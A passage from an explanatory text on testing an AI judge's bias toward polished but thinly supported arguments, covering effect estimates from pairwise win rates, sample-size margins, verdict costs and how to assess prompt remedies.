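| Supported against thin, both rough | 76 | 1.15 |
| Polished and thin against rough and supported | 63 | 0.53 |

The polish effect is about 1.52, the average of the first two gaps, and the support effect is 1.00, the average of the next two. Their difference of 0.52 predicts that the polished thin argument will beat the rough supported one 63 per cent of the time, which matches the last row. A clear mismatch would suggest that the judge weighs evidence differently when polish and support conflict, and the last row would be more reliable.

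The number of questions matters more than the number of repeats. With 40 questions, the margin of error on the 63 per cent could be as large as 15 points, so the judge might have no real preference. With 200 questions, the margin is at most about 7 points. Running five comparisons per question in two orders, three times each, would then require 6,000 verdicts. At the prices *Judging the Judges* reports for Gemini 2.5 Flash, that would cost a few dollars, far less than writing and checking the 800 texts.

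The test can also compare remedies, provided the user looks at both effects. A prompt that halved the polish effect would not be enough if it also halved the support effect, because the judge would still choose the polished but thinly supported argument about 56 per cent of the time.
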